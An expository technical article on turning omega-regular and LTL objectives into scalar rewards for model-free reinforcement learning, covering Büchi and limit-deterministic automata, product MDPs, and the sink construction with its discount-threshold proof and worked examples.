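# Recovering omega-regular objectives from scalar rewards with discounts near one

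## Omega-regular objectives, automata and the reward problem

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error. It receives a number called the reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the sum of the rewards. Some tasks are instead specified as requirements on behaviour that never ends. For example, a patrol robot should keep returning to its charger and never enter a danger zone. Omega-regular objectives are a large and mathematically well-behaved class of such requirements, named after the Greek letter ω, which mathematicians use for infinite sequences. Before a reinforcement learner can work on such an objective, somebody has to translate it into rewards. This is difficult because the behaviour that collects the most reward may not be the behaviour most likely to meet the objective.

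Designers can write the rewards by hand, but Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, call this tedious and error-prone, and recommend stating the objective in a formal language that a program can translate into rewards. Hahn, Perez and colleagues, in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, say the translation should be faithful, meaning that maximising the reward also maximises the probability of meeting the objective, and effective, meaning that ordinary algorithms learn quickly from it. The translation may use the objective and a few adjustable parameters, but not the probabilities that govern the environment, since a model-free learner neither knows nor estimates them. The faithful constructions are faithful only when a parameter is close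 enough to one, and most of the difficulty of the subject is in determining how close it must be.

### Environments, policies and runs

A Markov decision process (MDP) models the environment. It has a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$ and, for each state $s$ and each action $a$ available there, a probability distribution $T(s,a)$ over next states. A labelling function $L$ maps each state to the atomic propositions that hold in it, such as "docked" or "in the danger zone". A run is an infinite sequence $s_0, a_1, s_1, a_2, \ldots$ in which every step has positive probability. Its labels $L(s_0), L(s_1), \ldots$ form an infinite word, and an objective $\varphi$ is a set of such words.

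A policy chooses the next action, possibly at random, based on the whole history of the run. A positional policy ignores the history and picks one fixed action in each state. A finite MDP has only finitely many positional policies, and several proofs in this field use this fact because it guarantees a positive gap between the best value and the next best value among these policies. A policy $\pi$ and a starting state together determine the probability of every measurable set of runs. The satisfaction probability of $\pi$ is the probability that the labels of the run belong to $\varphi$, and the learner seeks a policy that maximizes it.

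### Two formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual notation for objectives. Its formulas combine atomic propositions with "not", "or" and two temporal operators. The formula $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ holds if $\varphi$ holds at the next step, and $\psi\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$ holds if $\varphi$ holds at some step and $\psi$ holds at every step before it. The formula $\mathsf{F}\varphi$, "eventually $\varphi$", is short for $\mathsf{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$, and $\mathsf{G}\varphi$, "always $\varphi$", is short for $\neg\mathsf{F}\neg\varphi$.

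The formula $\mathsf{FG}\,a$ means "eventually always $a$". A run satisfies it if every state from some step onwards has the label $a$, whatever happened before. The formula $\mathsf{GF}\,a \wedge \mathsf{G}\neg b$ means "infinitely often $a$, never $b$", as in the example of the charger and the danger zone. It doesn't limit the time between visits to $a$, so a robot that avoids the danger zone satisfies it whether it charges on every other step or every millionth step.

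Success is hard to reward directly for either formula, because no finite prefix of a run can confirm that the formula holds. A single occurrence of $b$ refutes the charger formula, but no finite prefix can refute $\mathsf{FG}\,a$. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) note in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* that, unless the learner has structural knowledge of the MDP, what it has seen so far is only evidence, not proof.

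The omega-regular languages include every LTL objective and some that no LTL formula can express, such as "label $a$ at every even-numbered step, anything at the odd ones". The standard definition of the class uses automata.

### Büchi and parity conditions

A Büchi automaton is a finite machine that reads an infinite word, each letter of which is the set of propositions true at that step. It has an initial state, transitions between states, and a set of accepting transitions. A run is accepting if it satisfies the Büchi condition, meaning that it takes some accepting transition infinitely often. Many papers use accepting states instead of accepting transitions, which makes no difference to anything that follows. A language is omega-regular exactly when some Büchi automaton accepts it. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) accordingly describes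 repeated visits to a target as the core of omega-regular and LTL objectives in MDPs.

An automaton is deterministic if each pair of a state and a letter has only one possible successor. Two states are enough for a deterministic automaton that recognizes $\mathsf{GF}\,a \wedge \mathsf{G}\neg b$. The first state is live and has an accepting loop for letters that contain $a$ but not $b$, and an ordinary loop for letters that contain neither. The second is a trap, which the automaton enters on the first $b$ and never leaves.

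No deterministic Büchi automaton recognizes $\mathsf{FG}\,a$. An automaton that did would accept the word in which $a$ always holds, so it would take an accepting transition after finitely many letters. If the next letter lacked $a$ and $a$ held from then on, the word would still satisfy the formula, so another accepting transition would follow after finitely many more letters. Repeating this forever, with a letter without $a$ inserted after each such transition, gives a word on which $a$ fails infinitely often but the automaton still takes accepting transitions infinitely often. The automaton would therefore accept a word that it should reject.

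One of two ways around this is to keep the automaton deterministic and use a richer acceptance condition. In a parity automaton, each transition has a whole-number priority, and a run is accepting if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. (Some authors, including Kazemi and colleagues, require it to be odd.) A parity automaton for $\mathsf{FG}\,a$ needs only one state, whose loop has priority 0 on letters with $a$ and priority 1 on all others. If $a$ fails infinitely often, the highest recurring priority is 1 and the run is rejecting. The Büchi condition is the special case with priority 2 on accepting transitions and 1 on the rest. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) notes that deterministic parity automata cover all omega-regular languages, but the rewards must then capture a more complicated condition. The earliest proposals, which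 derived rewards directly from the related Rabin automata, could miss the best policy.

The other way keeps the simple Büchi condition and allows the automaton some choice.

### Choices that need the future

A nondeterministic automaton may have several transitions for the same state and letter, and it accepts a word if at least one of its runs on that word is accepting. The choice of transitions can therefore depend on the entire word, including letters not yet read. In an MDP, those future letters are random and not yet known when a choice is made.

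Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a nondeterministic automaton yields the wrong probability. The automaton accepts every infinite word over the letters $a$ and $b$, but its transitions commit it to a guess about the next letter. For any word fixed in advance, some sequence of guesses is correct. But if a fair coin produces the letters, the probability that $n$ guesses in a row are correct is $2^{-n}$, whatever rule is used to make them. The probability of an accepting run is therefore 0, although the word belongs to the language with probability 1. The error comes from the choice of automaton, since a deterministic automaton with one state and an accepting loop accepts the same words and gives the right answer.

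An automaton is good for MDPs if, in every MDP, the best probability of meeting the Büchi condition when the automaton's choices must be made during the run equals the best probability that the word belongs to the language. The first probability can never exceed the second. Deterministic automata have this property trivially. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022) gives a sufficient condition: a Büchi automaton is good for MDPs if all the successors that a state has for a given letter accept the same words, so that the choice of successor never affects which words can still be accepted.

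Most work on rewards uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA). Its states are divided into an initial part and an accepting part. The accepting part is deterministic, contains all the accepting transitions, and is never left once entered. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) describes a version in which both parts are deterministic and the only nondeterministic choice is a jump from the initial to the accepting part, which reads no letter and occurs at most once in a run.

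Voloshin and colleagues draw a three-state LDBA for $\mathsf{FG}\,a$ (they write $y$ for $a$). The automaton can stay in $q_0$ whatever it reads, or jump to $q_1$, which amounts to guessing that $a$ will hold from now on. In $q_1$ it takes an accepting loop on every letter with $a$, and the first letter without $a$ sends it to the trap $q_2$. In *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*, Sickert, Esparza and colleagues build such an automaton for any LTL formula on the same principle. One component guesses which "always" parts of the formula will eventually become true and stay true, and a deterministic component checks the guess.

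Limit determinism does not by itself make an automaton good for MDPs. Suppose an LDBA must first jump either to a state that can only read the letter $a$ or to one that can only read $b$, and accepts everything afterwards. It accepts every word over $a$ and $b$, but if a fair coin chooses the letters, it accepts with probability at most one half. The usual constructions avoid this problem, and Hahn and colleagues call an LDBA "suitable" if it is good for MDPs. Every omega-regular language has a suitable LDBA, so using only Büchi conditions loses no expressive power, but it can require larger automata. Some constructions offer a number of jumps exponential in the size of the automaton they start from. A learner has to try these jumps out, whereas a model checker can find the right one by working backwards through a known model. For this reason the same 2019 paper introduces "slim" automata,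 which never offer more than two successors and are good for MDPs without being limit-deterministic.

### A small product

The product MDP runs the environment and the automaton side by side. Its states are pairs $(s,q)$. When the learner takes an environment action, the environment moves at random and the automaton reads the label of the state just reached. When the learner takes a jump action, only the automaton state changes. The automaton's choices thus become ordinary actions for the learner.

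In this example, a robot has two locations, an unlabelled corridor and a dock labelled $a$. In the corridor its only action is *move*, which reaches the dock with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. At the dock it can *stay* or *leave*, and both actions always succeed. The objective is $\mathsf{FG}\,a$. Two locations and three automaton states give six product states.

| Product state | Action | What happens |
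|---|---|---|
| (corridor, $q_0$) | move | (dock, $q_0$) with 0.8; (corridor, $q_0$) with 0.2 |
| (corridor, $q_0$) | jump | (corridor, $q_1$) |
| (dock, $q_0$) | stay / leave | (dock, $q_0$) / (corridor, $q_0$) |
| (dock, $q_0$) | jump | (dock, $q_1$) |
| (corridor, $q_1$) | move | (dock, $q_1$) with 0.8, accepting; (corridor, $q_2$) with 0.2 |
| (dock, $q_1$) | stay | (dock, $q_1$), accepting |
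| (dock, $q_1$) | leave | (corridor, $q_2$) |
| any state with $q_2$ | move, stay, leave | the robot moves as before; the automaton remains in $q_2$ |

This product has 24 positional policies. From (corridor, $q_0$), a policy that moves until it reaches the dock, jumps there and then stays meets the Büchi condition with probability 1. If it jumps in the corridor instead, its next move must succeed, so the probability falls to 0.8. A policy that docks and stays but never jumps meets the Büchi condition with probability 0, even though the robot stays at the dock forever and the objective holds.

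That last case is harmless. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) find the same mismatch in their own example and point out that there is always another policy that produces the same paths and jumps at the right moment. Maximising over all policies therefore gives the right value, provided the automaton is good for MDPs. They also note that after a wrong jump, a learner has to wait until the next episode to try again, where an episode is the stretch of experience between two resets of the environment.

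A positional policy on the product is generally not positional in the original environment, because its action may depend on $q$ as well as $s$. The robot carries out the policy by running the automaton as it acts and using the automaton state as its memory.

### Where runs end up

Fixing a positional policy on the product removes all choices and leaves a finite Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next with fixed probabilities. A recurrent class of this chain, also called a bottom strongly connected component, is a set of states that a run never leaves once inside and in which, with probability 1, it visits every state infinitely often. Every run enters a recurrent class with probability 1. From any state, some path of at most $n$ steps reaches a recurrent class, where $n$ is the number of states. Because there are finitely many states, these paths all have probability at least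 some $p > 0$. The chance of still being outside every recurrent class after $kn$ steps is therefore at most $(1-p)^k$, which tends to zero as $k$ grows.

Inside a recurrent class, the run takes every transition of the class infinitely often with probability 1. If the class contains an accepting transition, the class is accepting and the run meets the Büchi condition. Otherwise the class is rejecting, and the run takes no more accepting transitions after entering it. The number $N$ of accepting transitions in a run is infinite exactly when the run satisfies the Büchi condition. Under a positional policy, the satisfaction probability is the probability of reaching an accepting recurrent class.

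A run can take accepting transitions and still fail the objective. If the robot jumps in the corridor, reaches the dock and then leaves, it takes one accepting transition on its way to the trap, so $N = 1$. Such transient accepting visits earn reward but don't show whether the run satisfies the objective, and they are the main obstacle to a faithful scheme.

Positional policies are also enough. An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, such that a learner who keeps to those actions never leaves the set and can reach every state in it from every other. If an end component contains an accepting transition, a positional policy can take that transition infinitely often by picking, in every state, an action that starts a shortest path towards it. This works because each attempt has a probability of success bounded away from zero. Outside these components, the best policy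 maximises the probability of reaching one that contains an accepting transition, and a positional policy can do this too. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) state in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that, with a suitable LDBA, some positional policy on the product attains the highest satisfaction probability that any policy can reach in the original MDP. Later proofs use this result.

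When the model is known, an algorithm can find the accepting end components of the product and then solve a linear program for the probability of reaching them, all in time polynomial in the size of the product. A model-free learner has neither the graph nor the transition probabilities, so it must rely on the rewards it collects.

### One reward per visit, and an ordinary discount

The obvious scheme gives reward 1 at each accepting visit and 0 otherwise, and a reward received $i$ steps from now is multiplied by $g^i$, for some fixed $g$ between 0 and 1. Each accepting visit adds reward, and a run succeeds if it makes infinitely many of them, but a policy that maximizes the expected discounted reward may not maximize the probability of success.

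Voloshin and colleagues show this with a single decision. Action $A$ leads surely to an accepting state and back to it every second step. Action $B$ leads with probability $\alpha$ to a state that accepts at every step, and with probability $1-\alpha$ to a trap. $A$ satisfies the objective with probability 1 and $B$ with probability $\alpha$. Counted from the first possible visit, their values are

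$$V_A = 1 + g^2 + g^4 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-g^2}, \qquad V_B = \frac{\alpha}{1-g}.$$

Since $1-g^2 = (1-g)(1+g)$, the learner prefers $B$ exactly when $\alpha(1+g) > 1$. For every $\alpha$ strictly between one half and one, this holds once $g$ is close enough to one, and the learner then gives up certain success for a gamble. The paper claims that the learner prefers $B$ at every discount once $\alpha$ exceeds one half, which is too strong. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the preference changes at $g = 2/3$. At $g = 0.5$, $A$ is worth 1.33 and $B$ only 1.2, while at $g = 0.9$, $A$ is worth 5.26 and $B$ is worth 6.

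The loss can be much larger. Suppose that $A$ accepts only on every $k$-th step. Then $B$ earns more when $\alpha(1 + g + \cdots + g^{k-1}) > 1$, and as $g$ approaches 1 this condition approaches $\alpha > 1/k$. Hahn and colleagues (2018) compare a policy that is sure to visit every ten steps with one that visits at every step with probability 1/2 and otherwise never visits. The second policy is worse but earns more for every $g$ from 0.501 upwards. They also construct a small grid world in which maximising average reward per step, without discounting, leads to the same mistake.

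Lowering the discount does not always help, because a small $g$ penalises delay. Suppose action $C$ always leads to a state that accepts at every step, while action $D$ reaches a similar state two steps sooner with probability 0.6 and otherwise leads to a trap. Then $C$ is worth $g^2/(1-g)$ and $D$ is worth $0.6/(1-g)$, so the learner correctly chooses $C$ only if $g^2 > 0.6$, that is, for $g$ above about 0.775. The choice between $A$ and $B$ with $\alpha = 0.6$ required $g$ below 2/3, which is why $g = 0.5$ worked there. If a coin toss decides which of these two choices the learner faces, some policy succeeds with probability 1, but no ordinary discount makes that policy optimal.

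People still use the scheme. In their paper on faithful rewards, Hahn and colleagues concede that a constant discount, though "not technically correct", usually works and gives good results in practice. Presumably the tasks in question seldom offer a risky policy with much more frequent visits than a safe one, but a designer who does not know the environment cannot count on that.

As $g$ tends to one, the values of $A$ and $B$, multiplied by $1-g$, tend to $1/2$ and $\alpha$, the long-run fractions of steps with an accepting visit, averaged over runs. The same limit holds for every positional policy on a finite MDP. Raising an ordinary discount towards one therefore makes the learner maximise the frequency of accepting visits, although the objective requires only that they continue forever. The schemes that fix this remove, exactly or in the limit, the discounting for time between accepting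 visits.

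## Adding a sink that accepting transitions can reach

In 2018, Hahn and colleagues proposed what they describe as the first solution, in the paper that compares visits every ten steps with visits at every step. They presented the paper in April 2019 at TACAS, a conference on verification tools. They alter the product MDP so that every accepting transition has a small chance of ending the run, and the learner earns a reward only when a run ends this way. A run that keeps taking accepting transitions will eventually earn the reward, however much time passes between them, while a run that takes only a few will probably never earn it.

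### The augmented MDP

Write $T(x,a)(y)$ for the probability that action $a$ leads from product state $x$ to product state $y$, and $\Gamma$ for the set of accepting transitions $(x,a,y)$. The construction adds a new state $t$, the sink, which a run can never leave, and a parameter $\zeta$ strictly between 0 and 1. The transition probabilities of this augmented MDP, in the form that Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, use as part of a larger construction, are

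$$T^\zeta(x,a)(y) = \begin{cases}\zeta\,T(x,a)(y) & \text{if } (x,a,y)\in\Gamma,\\ T(x,a)(y) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad T^\zeta(x,a)(t) = (1-\zeta)\sum_{y:\,(x,a,y)\in\Gamma} T(x,a)(y).$$

Each accepting transition keeps a fraction $\zeta$ of its probability, and the rest goes to the sink $t$. Reaching $t$ gives a reward of 1, all other rewards are 0, and there is no discount. The expected reward of a policy is therefore its probability of reaching $t$. There is no choice of action in the sink, so the augmented MDP has the same policies as the product.

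In the robot example, only two rows of the product's table change. When the robot moves from (corridor, $q_1$), it reaches (dock, $q_1$) with probability $0.8\zeta$, the sink with probability $0.8(1-\zeta)$, and (corridor, $q_2$) still with probability 0.2. When it chooses to stay at (dock, $q_1$), it remains there with probability $\zeta$ and goes to the sink with probability $1-\zeta$.

Hahn and colleagues explain that nobody had used this small change earlier because it saves a model checker no work. They add that it does help a model-free learner, which no longer has to search for accepting end components. Once a run settles in an accepting recurrent class, it will reach $t$ with probability 1, so the learner doesn't need to identify the class.

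### A coin toss in place of a model

A learner can learn in the augmented MDP without anyone building it. Hahn and colleagues put a program called the interpreter between the environment and the learner. When the learner picks an action, the environment takes a step and the interpreter passes the new label to the automaton. If the automaton takes an accepting transition, then with probability $1-\zeta$ the interpreter gives the learner a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Otherwise, it gives no reward and the episode continues. The interpreter also sends the learner the list of available actions, including any jumps that the automaton still allows.

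The learner's experience then has the same distribution as in the augmented MDP. If an accepting transition leads from $x$ to $y$ with probability $T(x,a)(y)$, the episode takes that transition and ends with probability $(1-\zeta)T(x,a)(y)$, and takes it and continues from $y$ with probability $\zeta\,T(x,a)(y)$. The coin's bias depends only on $\zeta$, so the interpreter needs no transition probabilities. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) call this kind of conversion "simulatable" in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, and rely on it to argue that any algorithm that learns to reach a target state also yields one for LTL objectives.

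They also describe what goes wrong if a learner discounts by time, as most standard algorithms do. Reaching the target at step $k$ is worth only $\gamma^k$ instead of 1, where $\gamma$ is the discount per step. With the sink reward, this would bring back an earlier mistake, where the learner prefers the quicker but riskier action $D$ to the certain action $C$ if $\gamma$ is too small. The results below assume that the learner does not discount by time.

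### The probability of reaching the sink

Suppose the interpreter tosses all its coins in advance, and let $K$ be the number of the first toss that ends the episode. The chance that the first $n$ tosses all let the episode continue is $\zeta^n$, so $\Pr(K>n)=\zeta^n$. Now let a policy $\pi$ run in the unaltered product, where the run takes $N$ accepting transitions in total. With these coins, the same run would have reached the sink in the augmented MDP exactly when $K \le N$. The coins are independent of the run, so for a given $N$ this happens with probability $1-\zeta^N$, where $\zeta^\infty = 0$. Averaging over runs gives the probability $p^\pi(\zeta)$ that policy $\pi$ reaches the sink:

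$$p^\pi(\zeta) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\!\left[1-\zeta^N\right].$$

This formula does not depend on time. Action $A$, which is sure to accept on every second step, has $N=\infty$ and value 1. Action $B$, which with probability $\alpha$ accepts at every step and otherwise never accepts, has value $\alpha$. $C$ has value 1 and $D$ has value 0.6. The learner makes both choices correctly at every $\zeta$, although no ordinary discount would lead it to do so when $\alpha = 0.6$.

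The formula counts accepting transitions even in runs that later fail. If the robot jumps in the corridor, moves, and leaves the dock as soon as it arrives, then $N$ is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. This policy has value $0.8(1-\zeta)$, although it satisfies the objective with probability 0. If the robot jumps in the corridor and then stays at the dock, the policy has value 0.8 at every $\zeta$, which is the correct satisfaction probability.

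Hahn and colleagues give an intuitive reading of $\zeta$. After each accepting transition, the interpreter declares with probability $1-\zeta$ that accepting transitions will go on forever. With a larger $\zeta$, it takes more accepting transitions to reach the same probability that the interpreter has made the declaration. By the formula, this probability first exceeds one half after 7 accepting transitions at $\zeta = 0.9$, after 69 at $\zeta = 0.99$ and after 693 at $\zeta = 0.999$. The interpreter can err only by declaring success too early, because if accepting transitions do go on forever, it will eventually declare success with probability 1.

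### An error in one direction

Let $a^\pi$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ satisfies the Büchi condition in the product. Hahn and colleagues compare it with $p^\pi(\zeta)$ by considering where runs end up. In an accepting recurrent class, a run keeps taking accepting transitions, and the probability that it takes $n$ of them without entering the sink is $\zeta^n$, which tends to zero, so every state in the class has value 1. A rejecting recurrent class has no accepting transitions, so its states have value 0. In both cases the value equals the satisfaction probability, whatever $\zeta$ is. Any error must therefore come from accepting transitions that the run takes before it enters a recurrent class.

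The formula for $p^\pi(\zeta)$ makes the error explicit. Runs with $N=\infty$ contribute exactly $a^\pi$ to the expectation, and the other runs contribute the rest:

$$p^\pi(\zeta) - a^\pi = \mathbb{E}^\pi\!\left[(1-\zeta^N)\,\mathbf{1}_{N<\infty}\right] \ge 0,$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{N<\infty}$ is 1 for runs with finite $N$ and 0 for all others. The value of a policy is thus never below its satisfaction probability, and the two are equal when failing runs take no accepting transitions at all. (The 2019 version of the paper states in words that the value is "greater", but the earlier preprint has the correct sign, $\ge$.)

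How large can the error be? For any whole number $k$,

$$1-\zeta^k = (1-\zeta)(1+\zeta+\cdots+\zeta^{k-1}) \le k(1-\zeta).$$

Let $f^\pi$ be the expected number of transient accepting visits, that is, of accepting transitions that the run takes before it enters a recurrent class. This number is finite, since it cannot exceed the expected number of steps before the run enters such a class. A failing run takes all its accepting transitions before it settles, so

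$$a^\pi \le p^\pi(\zeta) \le a^\pi + (1-\zeta)f^\pi.$$

As $\zeta$ tends to 1, the value of every positional policy therefore tends to its satisfaction probability. It approaches monotonically from above, because $1-\zeta^N$ can only fall as $\zeta$ rises. The best value in the augmented MDP is thus an upper estimate of the best satisfaction probability, and increasing $\zeta$ can only improve it. The error bound is coarse, as Hahn and colleagues acknowledge. It counts transient visits even in runs that go on to succeed, although those runs cause no error.

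### Why a threshold exists

Although each policy's error shrinks to zero, a bad policy with many transient visits might still overtake a good policy with none. The scheme is faithful only if a single $\zeta$ rules this out for every pair of policies. The proof uses the finiteness of the set of positional policies, which contains an optimal policy for satisfying the Büchi condition and one for reaching the sink. At a small $\zeta$ these need not be the same policy.

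Fix a starting state and let $a^*$ be the best satisfaction probability. Some positional policies attain it. If all of them do, every choice is equally good and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, let $\delta$ be the gap between $a^*$ and the best satisfaction probability among the positional policies that fall short of it. This gap is positive because it is the smallest of finitely many positive numbers. Let $f_{\max}$ be the largest value of $f^\pi$ over all positional policies and all starting states, and choose $\zeta$ so that

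$$(1-\zeta)\,f_{\max} < \delta.$$

Now compare any positional policy $\pi$ that is not optimal for the Büchi condition with a policy $\pi^*$ that is:

$$p^\pi(\zeta) \;\le\; a^\pi + (1-\zeta)f^\pi \;<\; a^\pi + \delta \;\le\; a^* \;\le\; p^{\pi^*}(\zeta).$$

The first inequality is the error bound and the second follows from the choice of $\zeta$. The third is the definition of $\delta$, and the last holds because a value is never below the satisfaction probability. So $\pi$ reaches the sink with a strictly smaller probability than $\pi^*$, and a learner that maximises this probability will not settle on $\pi$. The same argument works for every larger $\zeta$. Since there are finitely many starting states, taking the smallest of their gaps covers them all. Hahn and colleagues later named this result the limit reachability theorem.

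Because the automaton is good for MDPs, a policy that is optimal on the product is also optimal for the objective in the original environment.

Palasamudram and colleagues use the same kind of gap to analyze a different algorithm, which estimates the transition probabilities. Once its tolerance for error is smaller than the gap, every policy within that tolerance of the optimum must be exactly optimal, because any suboptimal policy falls short by at least the gap. Their algorithm does not take the gap as an input, but the sink construction needs a $\zeta$ before learning starts. The theorem guarantees that a threshold for $\zeta$ exists, but that threshold depends on $\delta$ and $f_{\max}$, which in turn depend on transition probabilities that the learner does not know.

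A slightly weaker guarantee does not involve $\delta$. If $\pi$ is optimal for reaching the sink at some $\zeta$, possibly one below the threshold, then $p^\pi(\zeta) \ge p^{\pi^*}(\zeta) \ge a^*$. Combined with the error bound, this gives

$$a^\pi \ge a^* - (1-\zeta)f^\pi.$$

A designer who accepts losing at most one percentage point of satisfaction probability can therefore use any $\zeta$ with $(1-\zeta)f_{\max} \le 0.01$, even if some policies are almost as good as the best one. The designer still needs to know something about $f_{\max}$.

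### When some policy is certain to succeed

If some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1, then in theory $\zeta$ does not need to be close to 1. That policy has value 1 at every $\zeta$, so any policy that maximises the reward must also have value 1. But $\mathbb{E}[1-\zeta^N] = 1$ only if $\zeta^N = 0$ with probability 1, which means that $N$ is infinite with probability 1. Every optimal policy therefore satisfies the objective with probability 1.

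Conversely, if the best value is below 1 at even a single $\zeta$, then no policy is certain to succeed. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses the construction only for the equivalence that the Büchi condition holds almost surely if and only if the run almost surely reaches the new absorbing state.

In practice, the gap between the values can be too small for a learner to detect from samples. Hahn and colleagues designed a test model with two chains of 20 states. Every transition along the first chain is accepting, but the chain ends in a rejecting recurrent class. The second chain has no accepting transitions until it ends in an accepting class. By the formula, the first chain has a value of $1-\zeta^{20}$ and the second a value of 1. At $\zeta = 0.5$ the difference is less than one millionth. At $\zeta = 0.99$ the first chain has a value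 of only 0.18. So a high $\zeta$ can be useful for numerical reasons even where the theorem does not require it.

### A loop that accepts until it fails

When no policy is certain to succeed, a $\zeta$ that is too small can lead the learner to the wrong policy, even if its estimates are exact. The following example is not from the literature, and its numbers follow directly from the definitions above.

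A learner chooses once between two actions. Action $a$ leads to a loop in which every step is an accepting transition, but after each step the run falls with probability $\varepsilon$ into a trap, where it never accepts again. Action $b$ leads with probability 1/2 to a state that accepts forever, and otherwise to the trap. The moves into the loop and into the other states are not accepting.

For any positive $\varepsilon$, the loop fails eventually with probability 1, so $a$ satisfies the objective with probability 0. Action $b$ satisfies it with probability 1/2 and takes no transient accepting transitions, so its value is 1/2 at every $\zeta$. Let $v$ be the value of $a$. At each step in the loop, the coin ends the episode with a reward with probability $1-\zeta$. If it does not, the run is back in the loop with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Hence

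$$v = (1-\zeta) + \zeta(1-\varepsilon)v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{1-\zeta}{1-\zeta+\varepsilon\zeta}.$$

Take $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The loop then lasts 100 steps on average, so $f^\pi$ is 100 for the policy that chooses $a$.

| $\zeta$ | Value of $a$ | Value of $b$ | Bound $(1-\zeta)f^\pi$ on the error for $a$ | Better-paid action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.917 | 0.5 | 10 | $a$ |
| 0.99 | 0.503 | 0.5 | 1 | $a$ |
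| 0.995 | 0.334 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $b$ |
| 0.999 | 0.091 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $b$ |

At $\zeta = 0.9$, the learner strongly prefers $a$, the action that is certain to fail. At each step the coin gives the reward with probability 0.1, while the run falls into the trap with probability only 0.01, so the reward usually comes first. At $\zeta = 0.99$ the two probabilities are equal, and the learner still slightly prefers $a$ because the coin is tossed first at each step. At $\zeta = 0.999$ the run is about ten times as likely to reach the trap before the reward. The preference changes where $1-\zeta = 0.01\,\zeta$, at $\zeta = 1/1.01$, or about 0.9901, so the default value in the 2019 experiments, 0.99, would be slightly too small here.

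The condition in the theorem's proof is slightly stricter than necessary. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $f_{\max} = 100$, it requires $\zeta > 0.995$. At $\zeta = 0.995$, the true error for $a$ is 0.334, below the bound of 0.5. In this example, the condition gives the right order of magnitude for $1-\zeta$ but is too strict by a factor of about two.

A brief look at the loop would not reveal the problem either, because the loop lasts its first 50 steps with probability 0.605 and during those steps looks just like a loop that accepts forever. A learner that receives only the sink reward has to detect the difference from how often episodes end without reward, which it can do only if the coin lets most episodes run long enough for the trap to appear.

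### Actions with equal values

Many algorithms estimate a value for each pair of a state and an action, which is the best expected reward after taking that action once, and then pick an action with the highest value. Even with a suitable $\zeta$ and exact values, this can go wrong when the sink reward is undiscounted, because postponing success does not reduce the expected reward.

Hahn and colleagues give an example with one state and two loops, one accepting and one not. Both actions have value 1, since a learner that takes the non-accepting loop once can still take the accepting one. But a policy that always picks the non-accepting loop gets no reward. The robot faces the same difficulty at (dock, $q_0$), where it can jump at once, stay and jump later, or leave and come back. All three actions have value 1, and if the robot breaks the tie in favour of staying, it will never jump.

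The theorem still holds, because it is about policies that maximise the probability of reaching the sink, and the policy that always stays does not maximise it. But the values alone do not identify a good positional policy. The remedy in the 2019 paper is to choose uniformly at random among all actions with the highest value. The robot then eventually jumps at the dock with probability 1. It never jumps in the corridor, where jumping is worth only 0.8, and once it has jumped at the dock it always stays, because leaving is worth 0.

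### Ordinary rewards alongside the sink

A designer can also combine the sink with a preference among successful policies. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* gives an example in which a robot must keep patrolling four corner rooms. A wire hangs across the shortest route, and the robot can either repair it, with a 1/5 chance of being permanently disabled, or take a longer route and retrace its steps. If the designer only rewards each completed round and applies an ordinary discount, the robot may risk the repair to finish rounds faster.

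To prevent this, the paper ranks the two aims. The learner must first maximise the probability of satisfying the Büchi condition and then, among the policies that do so, maximise the reward discounted by $\lambda$. The construction uses two copies of the product. In the first copy, the learner collects its ordinary rewards, and after each step the run moves to the second copy with probability $1-\lambda$, which has the same effect on the expected reward as discounting by $\lambda$. The second copy has no ordinary rewards, but its accepting transitions lead to the sink with probability $1-\zeta$, and reaching the sink gives a separate reward $f$ (not the expected number of visits $f^\pi$).

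A large enough reward $f$ for reaching the sink outweighs any gain in ordinary reward. It also magnifies the error from transient accepting visits, because each premature trip to the sink yields $f$ instead of 1. In the paper's theorem, the designer therefore fixes $f$ first, and how close $\zeta$ must be to one depends on $f$. The patrol example avoids this issue because the long route succeeds with probability 1 and the second copy is correct for any $\zeta$. Hahn and colleagues used $\zeta = 0.5$ for it.

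### Late rewards

The construction needs a large $\zeta$, which delays the reward. Even a perfect policy takes $1/(1-\zeta)$ accepting transitions on average before it receives its only reward, or 100 at $\zeta = 0.99$ and 1,000 at $\zeta = 0.999$. If accepting transitions are rare, as in a long patrol, an episode may take a very long time to teach the learner anything. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) identifies this as the main drawback of the construction.

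They also find a way to calculate the probability of reaching the sink that suggests a remedy. A run can enter the sink only once, and each accepting transition that it takes before then sends it there with probability $1-\zeta$. If $M$ is the number of accepting transitions up to the end of the episode, including the one that leads to the sink, then

$$p^\pi(\zeta) = (1-\zeta)\,\mathbb{E}^\pi[M].$$

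(The paper's sentence introducing this equation divides by $1-\zeta$ where it should multiply, but the equation is correct.) The factor $1-\zeta$ is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change if the learner receives a reward of 1 at each accepting transition while the coin still determines when the episode ends. The learner then receives its first reward at the first accepting transition.

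## Discounting only when an accepting transition is taken

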